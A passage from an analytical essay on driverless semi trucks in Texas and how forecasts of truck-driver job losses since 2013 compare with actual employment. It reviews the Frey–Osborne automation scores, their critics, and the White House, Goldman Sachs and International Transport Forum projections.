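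By October, trucks with empty cabs were driving on public roads in ordinary traffic. *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) noted that only some of the state's autonomous trucks ran without a backup driver. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026) described one of Aurora's trucks, which cannot honk on their own, letting several cars in from a ramp on the 240 miles of interstate between Dallas and Houston.

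### Kodiak and the oilfields

Kodiak began where there was less traffic. It equips trucks that haul sand for Atlas Energy Solutions, largely on private roads, in the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas and New Mexico. Atlas owns the trucks, which run with no one aboard. It had ten in operation by the third quarter of 2025, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

Kodiak seems to have expanded since then. Haberler's *Kodiak AI hisseleri yükseldi* (2026), a Turkish news report, credited it with 40,000 paid driverless hours in the second quarter of 2026. A quarter has about 2,200 hours, so that would take at least 18 trucks running nonstop, with no time for loading. Either Kodiak had well over ten trucks by then, or 40,000 is a running total since the service began.

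These heavy trucks do work that once needed heavy truck drivers, so the jobs count, but they are not the long-haul jobs that most forecasters had in mind.

Kodiak AI is close to launching driverless trucks on the highway but has not yet done so. In September, Kodiak AI (2026) said it would launch driverless long-haul service by the end of the year and that its safety case was 93 percent ready. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, so the percentage measures progress on that argument, not the truck's safety. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that the company's trucks were completing the trip between Dallas and Houston without the safety observer taking control. Hays's *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks* (2026) reported that chief executive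 Don Burnette was talking about a first vehicle at the end of the year. On December 1 the company was still nearing its highway debut, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

Volvo and the Canadian developer Waabi started hauling customers' freight between Dallas and Houston in October, according to WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026). These runs probably have a person on board, because Volvo's autonomous-truck unit does not plan driverless operations with its factory-built tractors until early 2027.

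### What held deployment back

Lockwood wrote in 2018 that the technology for a truly driverless truck was close, though he did not expect a transformation soon. Highways have few pedestrians and no traffic lights, so the remaining problems were mostly rare events, such as a tire in the lane at night, a police officer waving traffic onto the shoulder, or a car coming the wrong way. Starsky's founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, blamed the company's failure partly on how expensive it became to teach software to handle each rarer situation.

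Safety is also hard to prove because fatal crashes are rare. Large trucks in the United States are involved in one roughly every 60 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that its driverless trucks are no worse, a developer would need them to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash. Aurora's 440,000 miles are about a quarter of one percent of that distance. At Aurora's best published pace, about 215,000 miles per truck a year, 25 trucks would need about 33 years to drive that far, and 200 trucks would need about four. Developers therefore have to rely on simulation, closed-course tests and engineering arguments, and someone has to decide when that evidence is good enough.

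Trucks also need more room to stop than cars. At 65 miles per hour in good conditions, a fully loaded tractor-trailer needs about 525 feet, compared with a little over 300 for a car. A driverless truck's sensors therefore have to recognize a stopped vehicle from well over 500 feet away, even in the dark.

If the power steering fails in an ordinary truck, the driver can still force the wheel around and get to the shoulder. A driverless truck needs a second steering system, a second braking system and a separate power supply as backups, and the manufacturer has to build them into the chassis. Four groups make nearly all heavy trucks sold in the United States, so a developer with working software may still have to wait for one of them. Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its trucks. Aurora hopes to put its third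 generation of equipment on Paccar's assembly lines, but production of that equipment will not start until the second half of 2027.

Federal law was a relatively small obstacle to driverless trucks. In 2018 the Department of Transportation said that it would no longer assume a "driver" had to be human. But a truck that stops on the shoulder must have warning triangles or flares behind it within ten minutes, and a driverless truck has no one aboard to set them out. Aurora and Waymo asked in early 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The department refused at the end of 2024, Aurora sued, and in October 2025 it obtained a temporary waiver.

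States decide whether driverless trucks may use their roads. Texas has allowed them since 2017, while California kept heavy autonomous trucks off its roads until 2026. Aurora and Kodiak received the first California permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The permits allow testing (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Los Angeles and its ports are the obvious next stop after Phoenix, so the lawsuit matters to companies hoping to run driverless freight across the Southwest.

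Still, state law cannot be the main reason driverless trucks have spread slowly. Texas had allowed them for eight years before Aurora launched there, and it has enough long-distance freight within the state to keep thousands of trucks busy.

Aurora lost $816 million in 2025 and $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $2 million. That quarterly loss would have paid about 4,600 heavy truck drivers the median wage for a year. The company can only justify such spending if it eventually sells the system in large numbers, and its smaller competitors ran out of investors before they got that far. A shortage of money does not fully explain the slow rollout, because Waymo stopped its trucking work despite having one of the richest parent companies in the world. The technical problems, including those the truck makers had to solve, look like the more basic cause, since each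 extra year spent on them added to the cost.

### How many drivers the present fleet could replace

Federal rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours before a long rest. A driverless truck that ran twice as long, 22 hours a day, would do the work of two full-time drivers. The share of jobs that driverless trucks could replace would then depend on how many there are, and nobody publishes that number for the whole industry.

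| Fleet | Trucks | Drivers replaced | Share of 2,062,040 heavy truck drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: five Aurora trucks with no observer, ten of Kodiak's | 15 | 30 | 0.0015% |
| Middle: 25 Aurora trucks, 25 of Kodiak's | 50 | 100 | 0.005% |
| High: Aurora's target of 200 by year-end, 100 of Kodiak's | 300 | 600 | 0.03% |

The middle row assumes that Aurora met its September target for the International trucks and that Kodiak's fleet has grown somewhat from ten trucks. It comes to about one driver in 20,000. The high row uses Aurora's year-end target and the Kodiak fleet size given in Knutsson (2026), *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs*.

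The assumption that each driverless truck replaces two drivers is probably too high for now. Aurora's best truck covered nearly 18,000 miles in a month, a pace the company called double the industry average, according to a call transcript in Statementdog's *Aurora Innovation Inc (AUR) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). That is about 600 miles a day, or ten hours at 60 miles per hour. One person could legally drive that far on any given day, but not every day of the month. A truck that ran 22 hours a day, seven days a week, would replace more than two people, because drivers are also limited to 60 hours on duty in seven days. That would raise the middle estimate from 100 drivers to about 130.

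These numbers are all too small to show up in the employment record. The standard error of the 2023 OEWS estimate was about 14,000 jobs, 140 times the middle estimate and more than 20 times the high one. Carriers would need about 10,300 driverless trucks to replace 1 percent of heavy truck drivers. Paxton expects Roush's production for Aurora to reach 1,000 trucks in 2027.

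## Frey and Osborne's 2013 probability of computerisation

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford engineer Michael Osborne gave heavy truck drivers a 0.79 probability of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. They scored 702 American occupations and concluded that about 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk. Heavy truck drivers made up roughly one of those 47 percentage points.

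### From 70 hand labels to 0.79

Frey and Osborne started with the O*NET database, which rates each job on the abilities and skills it requires. They matched its 2010 version to government employment figures and dropped the occupations that had no ratings. The remaining 702 occupations covered 138 million jobs.

Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers then labelled 70 of the occupations by hand. They chose the ones they felt surest about, read each one's job description and task list, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work if enough data were available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do every task in it, and a 0 otherwise. Taxi drivers, dishwashers and accountants were among the 37 occupations that got a 1, while surgeons, plumbers and the clergy got a 0. Heavy truck drivers were not in the sample, so the group did not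 judge whether a machine could do their job.

To score the rest, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings that they thought represented the remaining obstacles to automation. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four concern dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). Most of the ratings measure the level a job requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level and performing open-heart surgery is an example of a high one.

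They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how likely a new case is to belong to each class. It worked out a hidden number *f* for each occupation from the nine ratings and converted it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

When *f* is 0 the probability is 0.5, and the truck drivers' 0.79 corresponds to an *f* of about 1.3. The model estimates *f* with a Gaussian process, which assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of *f*. An occupation whose ratings are close to those of several jobs labelled 1 therefore gets a high probability. An occupation unlike any in the sample gets a probability near 0.5, so a middling probability can come from mixed evidence or very little evidence.

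Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it scored the first higher about 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a simpler linear model. The classifier agreed well with the labels, but the labels were opinions that could not be checked against outcomes because most of the technology was not yet in use.

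These are the scores for people who drive for a living:

| Occupation | Hand label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Driver/sales workers | – | 0.98 |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | automatable | 0.93 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | automatable | 0.89 |
| School bus drivers | – | 0.89 |
| Heavy truck drivers | – | 0.79 |
| Light truck drivers | automatable | 0.69 |
| City and intercity bus drivers | automatable | 0.67 |
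| Ambulance drivers | – | 0.25 |

The scores do not follow how hard the driving is. School and city buses are similar to drive, but their drivers' scores differed. Pizza delivery drivers, who count as driver/sales workers, cover much the same streets as parcel drivers, yet they scored 0.98 and parcel drivers 0.69. The nine ratings behind the scores do not cover traffic, weather, road type or stopping distance. Ambulance drivers probably scored low because they look after patients. Heavy truck drivers scored 0.79, the same as drywall installers, motorcycle mechanics and salon shampooers. The truckers' score measures how closely their dexterity, creativity and people skills matched those of the jobs that the group had labelled 1.

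Frey and Osborne's classifier gave light truck drivers a probability of 0.69, although the group had labelled the occupation automatable. The classifier could revise the labels because Frey and Osborne treated them as possibly mistaken. They counted an occupation as high risk if it scored above 0.7, so their estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk excludes light truck drivers. It includes heavy truck drivers, whom the group had not assessed.

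In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) recalculated Frey and Osborne's share of high-risk jobs using other probability cut-offs, and got 64 percent at 0.5 and 31 percent at 0.9. Heavy truck drivers are high risk at a cut-off of 0.75 but not at 0.8, and nothing in the method justifies choosing one of these over the other.

### What the 0.79 referred to

Read strictly, the 0.79 was the probability that machines could do all of a heavy truck driver's tasks. Frey and Osborne considered jobs "from a technological capabilities point of view" and put the time frame at "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated."

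Frey and Osborne gave several reasons for caution about their estimates. Employers may keep their workers if labor is cheap compared with the machine. Regulators may hold a technology back, and in 2013 California and Nevada were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars. Automating some of a worker's tasks may leave more time for the others. Their calculation also used the 2010 mix of jobs and made no allowance for growth in demand.

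Frey and Osborne were much bolder elsewhere in the paper, writing that "truck driving will soon be automated". They predicted a first wave of computerisation that would include most transportation and logistics workers, followed by a slowdown. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations computerised first.

Frey and Osborne's timeline does not follow from their method. The question they put to the group did not specify a date, and a job that is certain to be automatable could still take fifty years to automate. Coelli and Borland also objected to the idea of waves of automation. Frey and Osborne inferred a slowdown between waves from the small number of occupations with middling scores, but a logistic model trained on 37 occupations labelled 1 and 33 labelled 0 tends to push scores toward both ends, regardless of how technology develops.

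"A decade or two" from 2013 ends between 2023 and 2033, so it is too early to judge the strict claim, but the period that "soon" described has passed.

### How it became a forecast of job losses

Many readers treated these scores as a forecast of job losses, which assumes that employers will adopt whatever becomes possible and that nothing else will add jobs. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind those headlines*, traced most of the headlines about robots taking half of all jobs to this paper, which had more than 4,100 citations on Google Scholar by August 2019. Researchers, consultants and public bodies applied the American scores to Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and other countries, and the World Bank applied them to 40 developing countries, so all of these estimates depend on the same 70 labels.

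Critics also misread Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as a forecast of job losses. Michael Handel's 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which argued that fears of automation were exaggerated, described the figure in one place as the share of jobs at risk and in another as a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47 percent over 20 years. The technology policy think tank ITIF repeated the misreading in the title of a 2022 publication, *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen*.

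The 0.79 for heavy truck drivers is the probability that machines can do the entire job, not the share of drivers who will be replaced. Multiplying it by the 1,585,300 heavy truck drivers of 2013 gives about 1.25 million, but this is an average of two cases, one in which machines can do all of those jobs and one in which they can do none, rather than a forecast of job losses. The probability also does not account for how many carriers would buy the machines.

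Frey and Osborne had an opportunity to settle the matter when a journal published the paper in September 2016, amid the excitement about self-driving trucks. In *The future of employment*, Frey and Osborne (2016) repeated that they were not estimating how many jobs would be automated, but they kept the claim that computers were likely to replace high-scoring occupations "relatively soon". The disclaimer is a good defense against the headline writers, but a weaker one against readers who took the timeline from the paper itself.

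### Truck drivers since 2013

Between 2013 and 2025, employment rose 30 percent for heavy truck drivers and 27 percent for light truck drivers. Handel, whose figures include the self-employed, counted 1,798,400 heavy truck drivers in 2008 and 1,958,800 in 2018. That was a rise of 8.9 percent, while total employment grew 6.6 percent. Frey and Osborne had also called forklifts "imminently automatable", but the number of people operating them and similar vehicles rose from 610,300 in 2008 to 615,000 in 2018.

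The growth in truck-driver jobs counts against the first wave of computerisation forecast in "The Future of Employment". So few driverless trucks are in service that they cannot have displaced many drivers, even while total employment grew.

The paper's claim that automating truck driving was feasible has held up only in part. Trucks with nobody in the cab now carry freight on Texas interstates, and they began doing so within the two decades Frey and Osborne gave. But Frey and Osborne labelled an occupation 1, meaning automatable, only if machines could do all of it. Many truck drivers also load, unload and secure freight, and driverless trucks cover only a few routes, so heavy truck driving is not yet automatable by that standard.

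### Testing the scores across occupations

In the most careful test, Coelli and Borland compared the scores of 701 of the 702 occupations with the percentage change in each one's employment from 2013 to 2018, giving large occupations more weight. They left out hunters and trappers because the government does not publish employment figures for them. Since Frey and Osborne had not set out to forecast employment, Coelli and Borland tested only whether high-scoring occupations had grown more slowly than low-scoring ones, not whether jobs had vanished.

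| What the regression included | Difference in five-year growth between a score of 1 and a score of 0 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | −6.6 percentage points | 0.006 |
| Score and four broad job types | −2.7 points | 0.35 |
| Score and an index of routine work | −1.6 points | 0.70 |

Considered on their own, higher scores were associated with slower job growth. Employment grew by about 13 percent on average in an occupation with a score of 0 and by about 6.4 percent in one with a score of 1. The fitted line gives growth of 7.8 percent at the truckers' score of 0.79, so even someone who had known this relationship in advance would have expected an occupation with that score to add jobs. The scores explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

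Most of that small effect disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for a classification, used by economists since 2003, that sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mental or manual. Routine mental jobs, such as file clerk and cashier, grew by about 1 percent, and the other three types by 11 or 12 percent. Frey and Osborne had put 81 percent of routine mental employment in their high-risk group, so their scores were best at identifying clerical work, which economists already knew was in trouble. Coelli and Borland classed bus, taxi and delivery drivers as routine manual workers, a group whose jobs grew by about 11 percent.

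Five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two. If employers had not yet installed the machines, the scores could not have predicted changes in employment over that period, however accurate they were. The result is mainly evidence against the "relatively soon" reading.

ITIF followed the occupations for longer, from 2013 to the end of 2021, and reported a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and worse job growth. Risk therefore accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in job growth, which is more than Coelli and Borland found but still little. Insurance underwriters, with a risk score of 0.99, grew by 16.4 percent, while recreational therapists, the occupation with the lowest risk, shrank by 8.9 percent. These are only two of the 702 occupations, and the period includes the pandemic, which disrupted employment for reasons unrelated to automation.

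Handel, whose study often appears alongside these two, collected 27 occupations that four well-known works on automation, including Frey and Osborne's, had used as examples of jobs under threat. He split them by whether older computer technology had probably affected them already, and did not test the scores.

| Occupations cited as examples | Growth, 2008–2018 |
|---|---|
| Ten exposed mainly to newer AI and robotics, including heavy truck drivers | 13.9% |
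| Seventeen that older computing had probably affected too | 2.7% |
| All US occupations | 6.6% |

The group expected to suffer most from the new technology grew about twice as fast as the average. Writers chose the examples they found vivid, so the group does not represent all occupations well, but if anything that choice should have favored the pessimists' case.

Handel also calculated how unusual the feared losses would be. Of the 669 occupations he could follow from 1999 to 2018, only about 80 lost more than 45 percent of their jobs. Those occupations together lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999.

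A few occupations with very high scores did collapse. The number of telemarketers, who scored 0.99, halved between 2008 and 2018. But it had already fallen by 37 percent between 1999 and 2009, and government economists attributed most of the decline to caller ID and do-not-call lists. Later job losses or gains in a high-scoring occupation don't prove whether the reasoning behind its score was sound.

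Coelli and Borland thought the weakness began with the hand labels. The group labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although their tasks in O*NET include interviewing staff, advising managers and designing accounting systems. Under the wording of the question, the group also had to assume that the data was available, although gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Frey and Osborne did not explain how they combined the group members' opinions.

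Frey and Osborne chose dexterity ratings as obstacles to automation, so occupations that demand more dexterity should have scored lower. Coelli and Borland found instead that the average manual dexterity rating was 36 in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group and 22 in their low-risk group. This matters for truck drivers and other manual workers because a rating that should have lowered their scores was associated with higher ones.

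### Why truck drivers alone cannot settle it

Probabilities are well calibrated if things happen about as often as the probabilities imply. Frey and Osborne gave nine occupations, including heavy truck drivers, a score of 0.79. If their scores were well calibrated, about seven of the nine would turn out to be automatable. Heavy truck drivers could be one of the other two, and 0.79 would still have been a reasonable score.

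A single outcome gives some evidence about a forecast. Suppose that in 2033 machines still cannot do the whole of a heavy truck driver's job. Frey and Osborne gave this outcome a 21 percent chance. A skeptic who had put the probability of computerisation at 0.20 would have given it 80 percent, about four times as much, so someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should then lean toward the skeptic. But events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster rates at 0.79 still fail to happen about one time in five, so it would be rash to discard the other 701 scores because of this one outcome.

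A larger group of occupations provides a much better test of the scores. Frey and Osborne gave 56 occupations scores from 0.70 to 0.79, which imply that about 42 of them are automatable. If only ten proved to be, the scores in that range would be far too high. Related occupations should not each count as a separate test, though. A breakthrough in self-driving would affect taxi, bus and truck drivers at about the same time, so the driving jobs together may amount to little more than a single observation.

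A fair test would also need a deadline. Frey and Osborne wrote that one can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable only once it has been computerised, "at some indeterminate point in the future". By that definition, the evidence could support their forecast but never refute it. A reasonable deadline would be 2033, the end of the second decade of their forecast.

Independent assessors would then have to sample occupations from the whole range of scores and judge whether machines could do every task in each. The range matters because scores near 0.95 could be accurate while those near 0.75 were much too high. The scores should also outperform a simple alternative, such as the four job types. Coelli and Borland made that comparison, but they and ITIF both used employment as the outcome, which depends on demand, wages and regulation as well as on what machines can do.

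### The 9 percent reply

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected to classifying whole occupations as automatable or not. They estimated that on average 9 percent of jobs were automatable across 21 OECD countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria. In the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), they added that less educated workers faced greater risk in every country they studied. They later estimated 9 percent for the United States as well, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

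Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's task-based method used an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with those tasks, then used that relationship to calculate a probability of automation for each worker, so two people with the same job title could get different results. A truck driver who also negotiates with customers and trains new recruits would probably get a lower probability than one who only drives. They explained their lower total by noting that high-risk occupations often contain "a substantial share of tasks that are hard to automate".

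The objection is sensible, but it may not explain the 9 percent. Coelli and Borland, who were not trying to defend the 47 percent, concluded that differences between workers in the same occupation did not seem to account for the gap. They blamed the survey, which sorts workers into only 39 broad groups and covers a limited set of tasks. Broad groups average out the extremes. Suppose a survey put heavy truck drivers (0.79), city bus drivers (0.67) and ambulance drivers (0.25) into one group in equal numbers. The group's average would be 0.57, so with a cut-off of 0.7 none of the drivers would be at high risk, although the truck drivers would be if counted separately.

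The 9 percent is also not an independent estimate of what machines can do, because Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's scores, which depend on the 70 hand labels. Readers also mistook it for a forecast. *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, published by the policy group American Action Forum, warned against careless use of such figures but described the studies as suggesting that the number of jobs would fall by 9 to 47 percent.

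## The 2016 and 2017 forecasts of mass job losses

Frey and Osborne declined to estimate how many jobs automation would eliminate. Between September 2016 and mid-2017, other forecasters predicted losses ranging from 1.7 million trucking jobs to more than 4 million driving jobs of all kinds. Only one of these forecasts, a newspaper headline, has reached its target date, and it was wrong. The most detailed forecast runs to 2030. For it to come true, the number of American heavy truck drivers would have to fall at least six times as fast as it did after the 2008 recession.

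### Forecasts that counted every driver

According to Goodhall's *Beware the robo truckers*, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline about robots replacing 1.7 million truckers on September 25, 2016. In the article, which Transport Topics reprinted, analysts and industry executives forecast only that trucks without human hands at the wheel could be on American roads within a decade. The 1.7 million was the number of truckers in the country. Only the headline combined that number with the forecast, and nobody quoted in the article said that machines would replace all the truckers by 2026.

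A few dozen driverless trucks were running when the decade ended in September 2026, so the article's forecast barely came true, but the mass job losses in the headline did not happen. Employment of heavy truck drivers rose from 1,678,280 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015* to 2,062,040 ten years later. Trucking firms employed 1,470,300 people in August 2026, according to Carrier Atlas' *Truck transportation adds 4,800 jobs in August BLS report* (2026), slightly more than in late 2015. The headline did include the word "could", but few readers in 2016 would have taken that to mean that there might be no losses at all.

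In December 2016, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers made a more careful count. In the White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, the council estimated that automated vehicles might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing American jobs. It listed the occupations that consist mostly of driving and estimated a range for the share of jobs under threat in each. Occupations with more non-driving work got lower shares. School bus drivers, for example, also have to look after the children. The council then multiplied these shares by the number of jobs in each occupation in May 2015.

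| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Weight | Jobs threatened or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 0.8–1.0 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light truck drivers | 826,510 | 0.2–0.6 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.3–0.4 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed ride-hailing drivers | 364,000 | 0.9–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.6–1.0 | 108,580–180,960 |
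| City and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.6–1.0 | 101,170–168,620 |

Heavy truck drivers make up more than half of the total at either end of the range. A weight of 1.0 counts every one of them on an American payroll, including people who deliver concrete or unload at each stop. The upper figure for these drivers, 1.68 million, is therefore the size of the whole occupation, as is the newspaper's 1.7 million. Both figures seem to come from the same survey, since the article's average pay of $42,500 also matches the survey's.

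The council's economists acknowledged that their estimate left out any jobs the technology might create, and they wrote that the changes could take "years or decades". A job would also have counted as "substantially altered" if the driver kept it but no longer steered on the highway. Because the estimate measures exposure to automation and gives no date for job losses, the employment record can neither confirm nor refute it.

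The largest forecast, which also used the simplest method, came from the Center for Global Policy Solutions, a policy group in Washington. Its report *Stick Shift* (2017) estimated that a rapid move to autonomous vehicles would likely eliminate more than 4 million jobs. The center used census survey data for 2010 to 2014 to count 4.1 million people in driving occupations, including about 3.1 million drivers of trucks or delivery vehicles, almost 600,000 bus drivers, and almost 340,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs. It assumed, in effect, that all of them would lose their jobs.

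The center's researchers also gave good reasons to doubt a rapid transition. The head of Toyota's research institute thought it could take decades to perfect even Level 4 vehicles. Google's early 2013 prediction of three to five years already looked too optimistic, and the researchers suspected that companies gave such dates partly to win subsidies and favorable treatment. They added that trucks that could drive themselves only on interstates would not replace delivery or bus drivers.

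These doubts come late in the document, long after the claim in its introduction that the technology could eliminate 4 million jobs "in the near future". Commercial Carrier Journal, a trade magazine, took the number literally and calculated that a loss of 4 million would leave fewer than 80,000 truck-driving jobs in the country. The Center for Global Policy Solutions quoted the article on its own website.

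### Goldman Sachs and the missing 25 years

In 2017, Goldman Sachs economists put the losses much further off. They estimated that autonomous vehicles would eliminate about 25,000 driver jobs a month, or 300,000 a year, at the peak. FreightWaves' *Beyond the headlines* quotes them as placing that peak "about 25 years from now", or around 2042. They expected most losses to be several decades away because autonomous vehicles would only slowly become a larger share of all vehicles. Their estimate covered about 4 million truck, bus and taxi drivers, so the peak loss would be 7 or 8 percent of those jobs in a year.

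Several accounts repeated the forecast of 25,000 job losses a month but left out its 25-year timeframe. CBS News' *How Self-Driving Technology Could Cost Jobs* reported the monthly losses in a story about "the near future". Ausick (2018) wrote in *How Self-Driving Trucks Will Take Over Truck Driving Jobs* that the switch to self-driving trucks would happen slowly over the next decade, moving the forecast from the 2040s to the 2020s.

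The Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* kept the 25-year figure but attributed the whole loss to trucking and treated the peak year as the start of the losses. The table under that title shows the White House figures, a separate estimate with no date.

Nothing that has happened up to 2026 tests the Goldman Sachs figure. Its economists correctly expected a slow start, but so would have anyone who expected no job losses.

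### How the International Transport Forum reached 4.4 million

The International Transport Forum published its model and assumptions, so readers can examine its forecast in detail. Its 2017 report, *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport*, covers heavy truck drivers in the United States and 29 European countries. Automotive IQ wrongly described all of them as long-haul drivers. Associations of truck makers and road hauliers helped pay for the study, as did an international federation of transport unions.

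The researchers estimated that there were 2.4 million truck drivers in the United States and 3.2 million in Europe in 2015. The American figure is far above the survey count of 1,678,280 because it includes the self-employed and comes from household data.

The forecast of how many drivers would be needed in 2030 multiplied the projected distance driven by heavy trucks by the number of drivers per million kilometers. The projected distance rose in the United States and stayed roughly flat in Europe. The forecast assumed that the ratio would stay at 8.1 drivers per million kilometers in the United States and 17 in Europe. On these assumptions, the two regions together would need about 6.4 million drivers in 2030 without driverless trucks.

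The researchers estimated the number of drivers available in 2030 with a method that the consultancy Global Insight had used in 2005 in work for the American Trucking Associations. It multiplies the projected number of men in each age group by the share of that group who drive trucks. Among American male workers aged 25 to 34, the share driving heavy trucks had fallen from about 1.5 percent in the mid-2000s to just under 1 percent a decade later. The researchers assumed that the trends in these shares would continue at a slower pace, and scaled the result up to include women and drivers in other companies' fleets. They projected fewer than 5.6 million drivers, a shortage of at least 800,000.

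The researchers wrote four scenarios for how quickly carriers would adopt driverless trucks. Each also included a guess at how many would-be drivers would choose something else.

| Scenario | Long-distance routes | Cities | Would-be recruits who stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None in the next 20 years | None | 0% |
| Conservative | A few, from about 2030 | A few, from 2033 | 50% |
| Regulated | All, from 2028 | From 2030 | 80% |
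| Disruptive | Half, from 2021, then more | From 2022 | 65% |

The number of drivers per million kilometers falls in proportion to the share of driving done by machines. If trucks drove themselves for half of all kilometers, the American ratio would drop from 8.1 to about 4. In the Regulated and Disruptive scenarios, 3.4 to 4.4 million of the 6.4 million jobs in 2030 would be redundant, or 53 to 69 percent, which is the source of the "50 to 70 percent" figure.

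The Forum estimated that driverless trucks would directly displace more than 2 million people. This was lower than the number of redundant jobs because the Forum subtracted some 800,000 of the 6.4 million jobs that would have gone unfilled anyway, as well as would-be recruits who would have stayed away.

The forecast shortage was therefore an input to the forecast of displacement, and it made displacement look smaller. Suppose the shortage was a mistake. Either enough people were willing to drive, or freight needed fewer drivers than the Forum thought:

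| Millions, in 2030 | As published | If 6.4 million people were willing to drive | If freight needed only 5.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers needed without driverless trucks | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Drivers available | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Shortage | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Jobs redundant under fast adoption | 3.4–4.4 | 3.4–4.4 | 3.0–3.85 |
| Drivers without a job, before any recruits stay away | 2.6–3.6 | 3.4–4.4 | 3.0–3.85 |

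The last row rises in both cases. If driverless trucks had arrived on schedule and there had been no driver shortage, the Forum would have underestimated the number of people losing their jobs by 250,000 to 800,000. The 4.4 million figure does not depend on the supply of drivers and changes only if freight needs more or fewer of them. If no driverless trucks arrive, the same model predicts 800,000 unfilled jobs.

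The researchers acknowledged this weakness. They wrote that employers short of drivers can raise pay, but their comparison of supply and demand assumes that pay and conditions stay much the same. Economists dispute whether a shortage can last if pay and conditions can change. The researchers also estimated that driverless trucks would cut operating costs by about 30 percent, but left out the extra freight that lower prices would bring. They wrote that this probably exaggerated the job losses somewhat.

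Employment so far does not support the Disruptive scenario's guess that, from 2021 onward, 65 percent of potential recruits would stay away from trucking. Trucking firms reached their highest employment on record in October 2022.

### Scenarios that became predictions

The results depend most heavily on the adoption dates, and the researchers had little to base them on. They cited a 2014 survey of 220 people at a conference on automated vehicles, whose median estimate for the arrival of Level 4 vehicles on American freeways was 2020. They also cited a 2016 study that forecast no independent driverless operation before about 2035. They gave weight to recent company announcements as well. Ford planned to mass-market driverless cars by 2021, and the researchers calculated from Tesla's mileage figures that it could be ready for regulators at the end of that year. The Disruptive scenario also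 begins in 2021.

That scenario did not happen. The American industry's only notable driverless highway run in 2021 was TuSimple's 80-mile trip in Arizona. The Baseline scenario was also wrong. It assumed no driverless trucks on public roads for 20 years, but they have been carrying freight in Texas since 2025. Events so far are closest to the Conservative scenario, and slightly ahead of it. In that scenario, driver jobs begin to decline only in the early 2030s and are still around their mid-2010s level at the end of that decade. Europe would still be short of drivers.

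The Forum's researchers wrote that the four scenarios were "not probabilistic forecasts". If all four were equally likely, the expected number of redundant jobs by 2030 would be about 1.95 million, less than half of the 4.4 million that made the news. The average is that low because the Baseline and Conservative scenarios have practically no redundant jobs by then.

The International Transport Forum's May 31, 2017 press release, *Driverless Trucks*, reduced the condition to the phrase "according to one scenario" at the end of a sentence. A day later, Work Truck's *Autonomous Trucks Could Kill Millions of Jobs by 2030* (2017) left it out of the headline and reported that autonomous trucks "will lead to huge layoffs". FreightWaves reported that 70 percent of truck-driving jobs could be gone by 2030, without mentioning that this required governments on both continents to approve the trucks for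 long-distance routes within a few years.

The Forum shares the blame because its secretary-general, José Viegas, spoke with more certainty than its research supported. Inside Logistics reported that he told journalists driverless trucks could be common on many public roads within ten years, and that the remaining doubts were about "exactly when", although the Forum's researchers had written that progress could be "delayed or even derailed indefinitely". The Forum does not appear to have updated the scenarios since.

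### Which forecasts have come due

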